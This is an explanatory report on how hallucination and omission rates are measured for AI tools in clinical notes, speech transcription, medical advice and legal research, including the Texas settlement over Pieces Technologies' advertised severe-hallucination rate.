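Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note with instructions for colleagues and patients. Asgari and colleagues report 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These percentages match 40, 20 and 10 of all 191 hallucinations, which would put nearly half of the 84 major ones in the plan. Among the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem and 35% concerned their background, such as past illnesses, medicines and allergies.

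About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something said in the consultation. The researchers worried most about these, because someone who wasn't there may be unable to tell which version is true.

The 1.47% combines results from 18 experiments, so it is not the error rate of any one product. In one experiment clinicians wrote the notes, in another GPT-4 revised a deliberately bad note, and several used prompts that the researchers later improved or dropped. One dropped prompt accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

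### What changing the prompt did

Asgari and colleagues describe five of the prompts in enough detail to compare their errors. Each row of the table covers 25 notes.

| Prompt (experiment number) | Hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template (3) | 9 | 4 | 138 | 24 |
| Revised template (8) | at least 1 | 1 | 84 | 10 |
| List of facts extracted first (5) | 54 | 25 | 235 | 47 |
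| Fixed fields for a records system (6) | 4 | up to 4 | 191 | 61 |
| Revised fixed fields (11) | 3 | 2 | 54 | 0 |

Total and major errors usually rose or fell together. The revised template included instructions to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. With this template, omissions fell by 39% and major omissions by 58%. Revising the fixed-fields prompt cut omissions by 72% and eliminated the major ones. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note increased all four error counts.

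*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found a similar pattern in advice on treating strokes. A team of models had lower rates of hallucination (20.6% against 33.6%) and omission (24.5% against 38.5%) than a single model, and a better average safety score.

A lower total did not always mean fewer major errors. The fixed-fields prompt led to 191 omissions, 61 of them major, while the fact-extraction prompt led to 235, 47 of them major. That difference could be due to chance. Choosing a prompt by its hallucinations alone is a larger problem, because the first fixed-fields prompt produced fewer than half as many hallucinations as the first template but two and a half times as many major omissions.

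Even a count of severe hallucinations can favor the worse prompt. The revised template produced one severe hallucination, and the revised fixed fields produced two. A company that advertised only a "severe hallucination rate", as the clinical software firm Pieces Technologies did, would look better with the template. But the template's 25 notes had a total of 11 major errors across both kinds, while the fixed-fields notes had two.

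A hallucination rate can also make a change look worse than it was. Compared with Tortus AI's original prompt, the revised template produced slightly more hallucinations, mostly minor, but fewer omissions, both major and minor. Similarly, *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that longer notes tended to omit less but include more false statements. The omissions affected accuracy more because they were far more common.

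Some of the reported improvements are based on very few errors. Asgari and colleagues report a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, from four to one. If the two templates were equally prone to major hallucinations, five would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is much harder to attribute to chance.

### Invented text in Whisper transcripts

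Many note-writing tools start from a recording, so an error in the transcript can end up in the note. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, using 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for passages that differed and checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 clips (1.4%). Across both runs, 312 of about 26,000 transcripts (about 1.2%) contained it. The true rates are probably higher, because this method misses any invention that was the same both times.

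Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. They found violent, sexual or stereotyping content in 19%, false details such as made-up names or illnesses in 13%, and false authority in 8%, with some overlap. In one clip, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

This 38% isn't comparable with the 44% of hallucinations that doctors judged major in Asgari and colleagues' study, because Koenecke and colleagues classified the text by its content, not by its likely effect on a decision. A transcript that added "Thank you for watching!" to the story of Cinderella counted as harmful because it implied false authority. Most readers would spot that addition at once, but they might miss an invented medicine in a patient's account of an illness.

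Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Pauses seem to explain part of the difference. About 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained little or no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In an analysis that accounted for silence, word count and the speakers' backgrounds, longer silences were associated with more invented text. The remaining effect of aphasia fell just short of statistical significance.

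OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December, only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The team found no comparable inventions when it ran the same clips through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. But the clips had been selected because Whisper failed on them, which biased the comparison against Whisper.

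A follow-up by the same team avoided that problem. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 6,185 recordings and again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, at a rate of at least 0.9%. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 were in transcripts of speakers with aphasia. They collected the transcripts in October 2023, before OpenAI's update, so the results don't cover later versions.

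Whisper still had trouble with silence and noise. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested it on sounds without speech, for which the correct transcript is blank. The large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). This rate doesn't apply to ordinary recordings, but real consultations do contain pauses. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the same fault in a model that is still widely used and whose output developers have used to train other speech recognisers. One modified version, *CrisperWhisper* (2024), produced no harmful inventions on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but it repeated itself in a loop on ten of them.

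Developers usually compare speech recognisers by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate is a poor guide to the severity of errors, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a transcript that changes "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding".

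Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians grade 298 mistranscribed patient statements by whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition. No standard measure, including word error rate, matched the grades well. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better than those that count words. A hospital therefore can't assume that the system with the lowest word error rate makes the fewest dangerous errors.

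### Harm from missing advice

When a model gives advice instead of summarising a conversation, there is no transcript to show what it left out. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) therefore had doctors decide in advance what a good answer should contain. They wrote 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. For each case, three doctors rated every action from 1 to 9.

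| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Appropriate: leaving it out could cause severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain |
| 3, 2, 1 | Inappropriate: doing it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm |

A grading model then compared each AI system's answers with the ratings. Across 20 general models and four specialised clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

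Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any system they tested. A model that gave no advice would therefore rank as the most dangerous by this measure, even though its hallucination rate would be zero.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from bad advice and harm from missing advice separately. All six models had a higher average score for omissions than for bad advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for bad advice and 1.13 for omissions, while Mistral Large scored 0.61 and a less harmful 0.86. A hospital that compared the two models on bad advice alone would therefore see a much larger advantage for GPT-5.2 than one that considered both scores. The grader, Claude Opus, was one of the six models and had the best omission score, so it may have favoured its own answers.

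Doctors using AI summaries of patients' records also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such a tool. Most of the comments were positive. One hallucination, which was potentially serious, described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the narrowing was moderate.

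Omissions may also be harder to catch, since an incomplete answer can look complete. Wu and colleagues tested 101 physicians on the study's cases and found that access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans. But the physicians often left out the model's appropriate recommendations, and their plans still scored below those of leading models alone, so a doctor's review does not guarantee that the best advice reaches the patient.

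The omission figures depend on how much an answer is supposed to cover. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The severe-error rates are most relevant to someone who treats the answer as a complete plan.

### How reliable the grades are

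Severity grades are less reliable when graders disagree. The two clinicians in the study by Ellis and colleagues gave the same grade 79% of the time. Their *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.54. Most disagreements were over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one, so they matter less for a count of severe errors.

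In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study of health workers in Nigeria, clinicians agreed less about safety (kappa 0.44–0.50) than about the other qualities they rated. The researchers suggest that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how many warnings they expect.

Wu and colleagues report much higher agreement, 95.5%, but they counted physicians as agreeing if their scores were within two points of each other. Scores of 7, 8 and 9 therefore counted as agreement, even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. Agreement was 84% by a stricter standard, which required at least two of the three scores to be identical and the third to differ by no more than a point.

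Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, to guard against exaggeration. This rule makes a severe label more trustworthy but leaves out some severe errors. If each physician independently recognised a severe error 80% of the time, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Grading with a model still requires human judgement. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study in which different models showed almost no agreement when giving absolute scores. The grader used by Wu and colleagues agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.78), but its task was easier because it only had to match answers to actions that physicians had already rated.

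All these grades concern possible harm. Asgari and colleagues based their risk assessment on standards for medical devices, but they combined the severity of an error's consequences with the likelihood of the error rather than the likelihood of harm. Their assessment therefore doesn't account for whether a doctor would notice the mistake. Wu and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of harm in real care.

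Even a fairly large study may find only a few severe errors. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. Of the 256 records from each source, reviewers rated 8 by DeepSeek, 5 by ChatGPT and 2 by physicians as potentially very harmful. The researchers report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02), but an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.16. A test that paired records by patient might give a lower value. If the true rates were the 2% and 0.8% observed for ChatGPT and physicians, a study would need about 1,500 records from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

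## Pieces Technologies and a claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas-area company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses, advertised to hospitals a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The two sides settled in September 2024, and the company denied wrongdoing.

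### From 0.1% to 0.001%

In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients in seven months. The top of the announcement gave a hallucination rate of "<.001", and the text gave the same figure as a percentage, less than 0.1%, but called it the severe hallucination rate.

Later that year, with the total above 2 million, the company put its severe rate at under 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*. That limit is a hundredth of the August figure. The two figures have the same digits, but the percent sign is probably not a mistake, because Pieces also advertised the rate as "<1 per 100,000". Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, had also said in August that the rate was improving rapidly and heading for less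 than one error in a million summaries.

The company called the new figure an "observed" rate. According to Pieces Technologies' *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*, the company also guaranteed very low rates in its contracts and audited them through its own SafeRead programme. SafeRead combines AI that looks for errors with oversight by board-certified clinicians.

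### The settlement

The Texas Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. It said an investigation had found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The press release did not give its own measured error rate.

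Paxton relied on the state's general law against deceptive trade practices. In *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the law firm Manatt describes the case as the first settlement by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software. It adds that states don't need new legislation to bring such cases. Massachusetts had warned in April 2024 that unsubstantiated claims about an AI system's capabilities break its consumer-protection law.

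The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which a company makes formal promises to the attorney general about its future conduct. The law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarises the terms. For five years, whenever Pieces cites a metric about its generative AI in marketing, it must explain what the metric means and how it was calculated. Pieces can avoid this duty by hiring an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing methods or the definitions of its metrics.

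Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data or models it used to train its products, what the products are for, and what limitations it knows of or reasonably could know of. It must warn them that inaccurate output could cause physical or financial injury, and explain how to prevent misuse. These warnings must go in writing to current and future customers, according to Manatt. Pieces paid nothing, but under Texas law breaking its promises would count as prima facie evidence (enough unless the company rebuts it) that it had violated the consumer-protection act.

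The company objected strongly to the press release in a statement reported in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). It maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products, and that there is no evidence that the public was ever at risk. It added that the agreement expires after five years and that the attorney general can rescind it after one. WilmerHale, by contrast, describes the ban on misrepresentations as permanent.

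Pieces reasonably argues that an allegation followed by a settlement doesn't establish that its figure was wrong. Its objection about safety is weaker, because a duty to warn hospitals that inaccurate output could injure patients concerns safety, whatever word the agreement uses. Neither the press release nor the company's reply gives the number of summaries checked, and without that number a hospital can't tell who was right.

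### How many summaries someone would have to check

If clinicians check 1,000 summaries and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be well above zero. The usual margin-of-error formula is no help here, because it gives a margin of zero when the count is zero. Statisticians instead ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the chance that *n* summaries in a row contain no severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

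**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to tests for harmful output and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors have long used it to estimate the risk of complications they haven't yet seen.

| Summaries checked, with no severe errors | 95% upper bound on the severe-error rate |
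|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Pieces could therefore have supported its August 2023 claim of less than 0.1% with about 3,000 checks that found no errors. The later claim needed about 300,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the first number as 2,995, as does *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which is about errors in reading financial documents.

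Published trials of similar software are far smaller. In a Stanford University (2026) report on a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and judged none likely to cause severe harm. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three it supports only a claim that the rate is below about 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

Even a much larger check could miss an error rate well above the advertised limit. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times that limit, a check of 10,000 summaries would still find no severe errors about 37% of the time.

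A product that meets the claim can also easily fail the test. If the true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, a sample of 300,000 would contain no severe errors only about 22% of the time. A tester who found one severe error would need about 474,000 checks in total to support the same claim, and a tester who found two would need about 630,000.

In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. At that pace, labeling 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. A clinician looking only for severe errors could go faster, but at five minutes per summary the job would still take 25,000 hours. The 3,000 checks for the August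 claim would take 250 hours at five minutes each, or 4,600 hours at 92 minutes each.

### Missed errors and related summaries

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they miss half, a clean check of 300,000 summaries shows only that the rate of *noticed* errors is below 1 in 100,000. The true rate could be twice that, or 1 in 50,000. To support the original claim, they would need 600,000 clean checks:

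**summaries needed ≈ 3 / (claimed rate × share of severe errors caught)**

Automated checkers would cut the labour, but they miss errors too. Abridge, which also sells software for clinical notes, reported that its own checker caught 97% of unsupported statements on an internal benchmark and that OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 82%, according to HLTH (2025). If those shares held for severe errors, the formula implies that a test would need about 309,000 summaries with Abridge's checker and 366,000 with GPT-4o. Clinicians would need to read only the summaries the checker flagged, though they might dismiss some real errors. A tester can estimate the share caught by planting known errors among the summaries and counting how many the reviewers find.

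A company can't avoid this work by counting complaints. Suppose clinicians carefully check 20,000 of 2 million summaries and find 10 severe errors. The rate among the checked summaries is 0.05%. Dividing the same 10 errors by all 2 million gives 0.0005%, which is below the advertised limit but assumes that the unchecked summaries contain no severe errors. Pieces' August 2023 announcement doesn't state which denominator the company used. It quotes a hospital's chief medical officer, who took the small share of edits by clinicians as a sign of quality. Clinicians may have made few edits because there were few errors, or because they were busy and read quickly.

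The checks also have to be independent. Pieces' figures for August 2023 imply about 14 summaries per patient, and an invented allergy in one summary might well reappear in the next. If reviewers checked every summary for a group of patients, 300,000 summaries would cover only about 21,600 people. In the extreme case, where each patient's summaries were either all wrong or all right, this would amount to 21,600 independent checks, and the upper bound would be about 1 in 7,200. Drawing summaries at random from all the software's output would avoid most of this problem.

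Even a random sample of old summaries may be weak evidence about the current product, because Pieces advertised rapid changes to its software. It also advertised versions tailored to individual hospital units and even physicians. A pooled rate could hide one unit's version that made severe errors 50 times as often as the rest. Supporting the claim separately for each of ten versions would take ten samples of 300,000.

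The claim may still have been true, since a product can have a very low error rate that nobody has the resources to demonstrate. But advertising such a rate as a fact implies that the company has evidence for it, and a hospital has no practical way to collect that evidence itself before buying.

### What the advertised rate would mean in use

About a week before the settlement, Pieces Technologies (2024) announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Its claimed rate of fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 would mean fewer than about 54 severe errors in that many summaries. At the 0.1% limit advertised in August 2023, the maximum would be about 5,400.

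Hospital staff may catch some errors before they harm patients, so neither number is a count of injured patients. If Pieces counted only the errors that remained after its SafeRead clinicians had made corrections, the rate already reflected some detection as well as severity, and was closer to a measure of risk than most hallucination rates.

The product stayed in use after the settlement. When Smarter Technologies, which sells billing software to hospitals, bought Pieces in September 2025, it said Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million clinical documents. If the advertised limit held for every type of document, those documents would contain up to about 100 severe errors.

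### What counted as severe

Pieces said that it based its rate on a risk-classification system that took several years to build, and that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care. Dividing errors by severity was a reasonable response to that gap, but it made the advertised rate depend on which errors the company counted as severe.

In a study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found about 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes written by GPT-4. That is nearly 19,000 times the limit Pieces advertised for severe errors per summary. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-4 notes came from one model with no correction, whereas Pieces used several models and clinicians to catch errors. Pieces may also have reserved "severe" for much worse errors than those the doctors called "major." A hospital can't tell how much of the gap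 is due to better software unless it knows how Pieces defined "severe."

Clinicians can disagree about how harmful a single error is. In the Stanford trial, one physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it left out that a patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers decided that the omission posed no risk. Because it was an omission, it wouldn't count towards a hallucination rate.

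People can also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Abridge gives the example of a note that mentions diabetes when the conversation mentioned only metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood test for monitoring the disease. It treats this as a reasonable inference, but acknowledges that clinicians may disagree about such cases. If two reviewers disagreed about whether an error was severe in just 1 summary in 10,000, their rates could differ by ten times the advertised limit of 1 in 100,000.

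The terms that WilmerHale and Manatt describe don't set a standard definition of "severe" or a minimum number of checks. Pieces can use its own classification if it explains its definition and method, or if an independent auditor supports the resulting claim. A hospital could use that explanation to judge whether the sample was large enough, but if Pieces chose the auditor instead, the hospital would have to ask the auditor how many summaries it had checked.

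## Legal research tools and errors that users miss

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both began selling chatbots that search their databases of cases and statutes and write an answer from the results. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, said its assistant did not make up facts.

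Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), who tested three of the products at Stanford and Yale, report in *Hallucination-Free?* that no vendor backed these claims with clear evidence. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025, but the results are for products from spring 2024.

### The Stanford test

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so that they couldn't later pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam materials, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

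Graders with legal expertise first decided whether each answer was correct, then checked the citations of the correct ones. A correct answer was *grounded* if its sources supported its main claims, *misgrounded* if it cited sources that didn't, and *ungrounded* if it cited nothing. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. For example, an answer that correctly stated that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as a hallucination. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. An extra grader independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

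| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less than OpenAI's GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers than Lexis+ AI, and nearly half of those were hallucinated, yet the two tools look equally safe when hallucinations are counted as a share of all questions.

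Westlaw's answers were longer, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long and its errors per word had stayed the same, about 26% of them would have contained an error, so length could account for roughly half the gap between the two tools.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that this was the right tool for researching case law and that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for it. Stanford replied that the company had refused several requests for access to AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that the study had also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations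 without mentioning that he was talking about AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, showed about 90% accuracy. It suggested that the study included questions its customers rarely or never ask. Such questions may explain part of the difference, but Magesh and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on general research questions, and the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which are probably among the least typical.

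LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than Stanford found. It said a "linked" citation is one the user can open and review, and that citations it can't validate appear without a link. By that definition, a wrong answer can still have hallucination-free citations. When asked about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited a real case decided by someone else. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet LexisNexis's definition.

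### Newer tests

In July 2025 the testing firm Vals AI put about 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT, legal products from three smaller companies, and a group of lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that the AI products were about 80% accurate when they gave an answer. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74–78% and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products beat ChatGPT mainly on the quality of their sources.

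Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted in its headline that the market leaders were absent. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the published results may have favoured products that did well.

A later Vals AI test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), produced much lower scores. It gave thirteen models 413 research questions and tools for searching the web and case law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions. The questions were different from those in the earlier test, and the 42.9% counts only fully correct answers, so the lower scores don't show that legal AI got worse after 2025. Search tools also don't always help. GPT-5.2 Thinking did no better on HalluHard's legal questions with search than without it.

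Fewer studies have tested the two market leaders' newer tools. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state had a given unemployment insurance law. Westlaw AI's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI's answered 64% correctly. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

Westlaw found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI made far fewer false claims but missed 71% of the laws. A lawyer can check a false "yes" by reading the cited statute, but has no citation to check when a tool leaves a state off its list.

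The scores for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI may both be too low because the answer key, compiled by government attorneys, had gaps. When the researchers corrected it for a third tool, which some of them had helped develop, that tool's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They didn't make the same corrections for the other two. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the context.

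Most of the fake citations that reach courts seem to come from general chatbots, not legal research tools. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake, meaning the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

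### Real cases that do not support the claim

As with research papers, a database search will expose an invented case but not a real one cited for a point it doesn't support. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that a quick skim may also miss the error, because the real case often concerns a related area of law. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem with both Westlaw's and Lexis's AI. In the defender's example, a user asks whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, and the tool gives a reasonable-sounding answer but cites a case that doesn't support it.

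Magesh and colleagues found errors that only a careful reader would catch. Westlaw cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and cited the decision that had struck it down. In other answers, Westlaw stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that Westlaw removes citations to overruled cases after writing the answer, which would make the claims that most need checking harder to spot.

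A single hallucination rate can fall while users miss more errors, if a larger share of the errors are hard to notice. Suppose users miss 5% of made-up cases and 60% of real cases that don't support the claim they are cited for. A tool that cites fewer made-up cases but more real cases that don't support its claims could then make fewer errors overall and still leave users with more that they miss.

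| Out of 1,000 answers | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answers citing an invented case | 40 | 0 |
| Answers citing a real case that doesn't support the claim | 20 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 6% | 3% |
| Errors that users miss | 14 | 18 |

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that a single error percentage conflates very different risks. If the answer is right and only the reference is wrong, he says, a researcher will easily notice on reading the cited case and will still have the right answer. He worries more about answers that are entirely wrong, which he calls quite rare.

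Dahn is right about the percentage, and the Stanford rate counts a bad reference in a correct answer the same as a wrong answer. But his low estimate of the risk depends on users reading the cases. If they do, the newer tool in the example is clearly better, because they will catch most errors of both kinds.

Software can do some of this reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of their excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. An agent using GPT-5 found 83% of the misstated holdings, while weaker models found only about half. Across all types of error, the GPT-5 agent found 84%, but 59% of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but 24% of its flags were false alarms. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary briefs than in this test, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

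### Errors that courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October, about two thirds were from the United States by Vaquill AI's count (2026), partly because American court records are easier to search.

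Both lawyers and people representing themselves filed the material. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, noted that the database listed 239 cases involving US lawyers in February 2026. Liu and colleagues report that the share filed by people without lawyers has risen every year. These filers often can't afford the commercial legal databases that would expose a fake.

Opposing lawyers sometimes find the errors that users miss. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In a Delaware case, the court found the false authorities itself and issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes another court that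 sanctioned a lawyer but awarded his opponents nothing because they hadn't alerted it to the fake citations.

Penalties are often lighter. New York's state judges have not imposed big fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who was fined $1,000 and sent on a three-hour course but still won part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits. The court and the other side have still wasted time on the fabricated material.

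The database can't provide an error rate, because that would require a count of AI-assisted filings and of all the errors in them, including those that nobody noticed. Like OpenAI's test set of conversations that users had flagged, the database contains only errors that somebody caught, and it leaves out those that lawyers fixed before filing. In July 2025 Charlotin suspected that there were many more cases than he had recorded. By November 2026 he had concluded that there were not that many, "all things considered".

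The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Part of the fall may also reflect a shift towards errors that courts are less likely to notice. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Counts for recent quarters can also rise as older decisions are found. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave 1,264 cases for the year so far, but by late November the count for the first three quarters alone was 1,273.

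*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Its conservative estimate for 2025 was 146,932 hallucinated citations, and journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. Researchers could get a fuller count for court filings by checking a random sample in the same way, although the US federal system charges by the page for access. This method would still miss citations to real sources that don't support the claim.

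### A correction that kept the error

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who cited real cases in a court filing but attributed nonexistent quotations to them. When told about this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place.

| Check | Original filing | Corrected filing |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited cases exist? | Passes | Passes |
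| Do the quotations appear in them? | Fails | Nothing left to check |
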